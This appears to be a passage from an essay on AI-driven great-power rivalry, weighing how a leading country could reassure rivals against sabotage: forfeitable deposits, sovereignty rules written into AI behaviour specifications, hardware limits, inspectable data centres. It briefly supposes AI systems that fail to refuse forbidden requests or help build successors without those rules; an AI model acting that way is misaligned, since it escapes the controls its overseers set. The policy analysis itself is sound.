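A could try to make sabotage unnecessary by reassuring its rivals, a strategy Patell and Guest explored for the United States in February 2026. But a promise made today has to hold after the balance of power has changed. An American government that could dominate the world might no longer care about its reputation, because other countries could do little to punish it. A later president might also have different aims from the one who made the promise.

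Spending money to show good intentions wouldn't help much. An aggressive government would gain even more than a peaceful one from preventing an attack while it was still vulnerable, so it would be at least as willing to pay. Patell and Guest see more promise in deposits that a country would forfeit if it broke its word. But the deposit would have to be worth more than the gains from domination, which could be enormous.

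They also suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI systems should behave. This would be easy and might do some good as a signal. It could serve as a guarantee only if AI systems reliably refused forbidden requests and never helped to build a successor without the same rule, and developers don't yet know how to ensure either. Rivals would also want proof that no other system was running in a secret data centre. Special hardware could limit what AI systems can do, but might take several years to develop.

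Partial reassurance may be enough to prevent a war. Suppose B's government thinks there is a 40% chance that AI can make any country dominant, a 50% chance that A's country will be the first to become dominant, and a 50% chance that it would then threaten B's survival. The combined risk is 10%. If A's measures halve the last probability, the risk falls to 5%, which could be too low to justify a war. Patell and Guest add that restraint is easier to demonstrate if rivals expect the leader's advantage to be temporary, since the leader's promises only have to last until the rivals catch up. A capped lead also helps because B would keep enough power to punish A for breaking its promises.

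Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Because neither would fully trust the promise, each would also gather better intelligence, keep investing in AI, and protect its data centres by hiding, hardening and dispersing them. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend almost the opposite. They want data centres that rivals can inspect, built far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. Mazarr's proposal makes a surprise attack less tempting, but a country that hides its data centres to protect them looks much like one hiding a bid for dominance.
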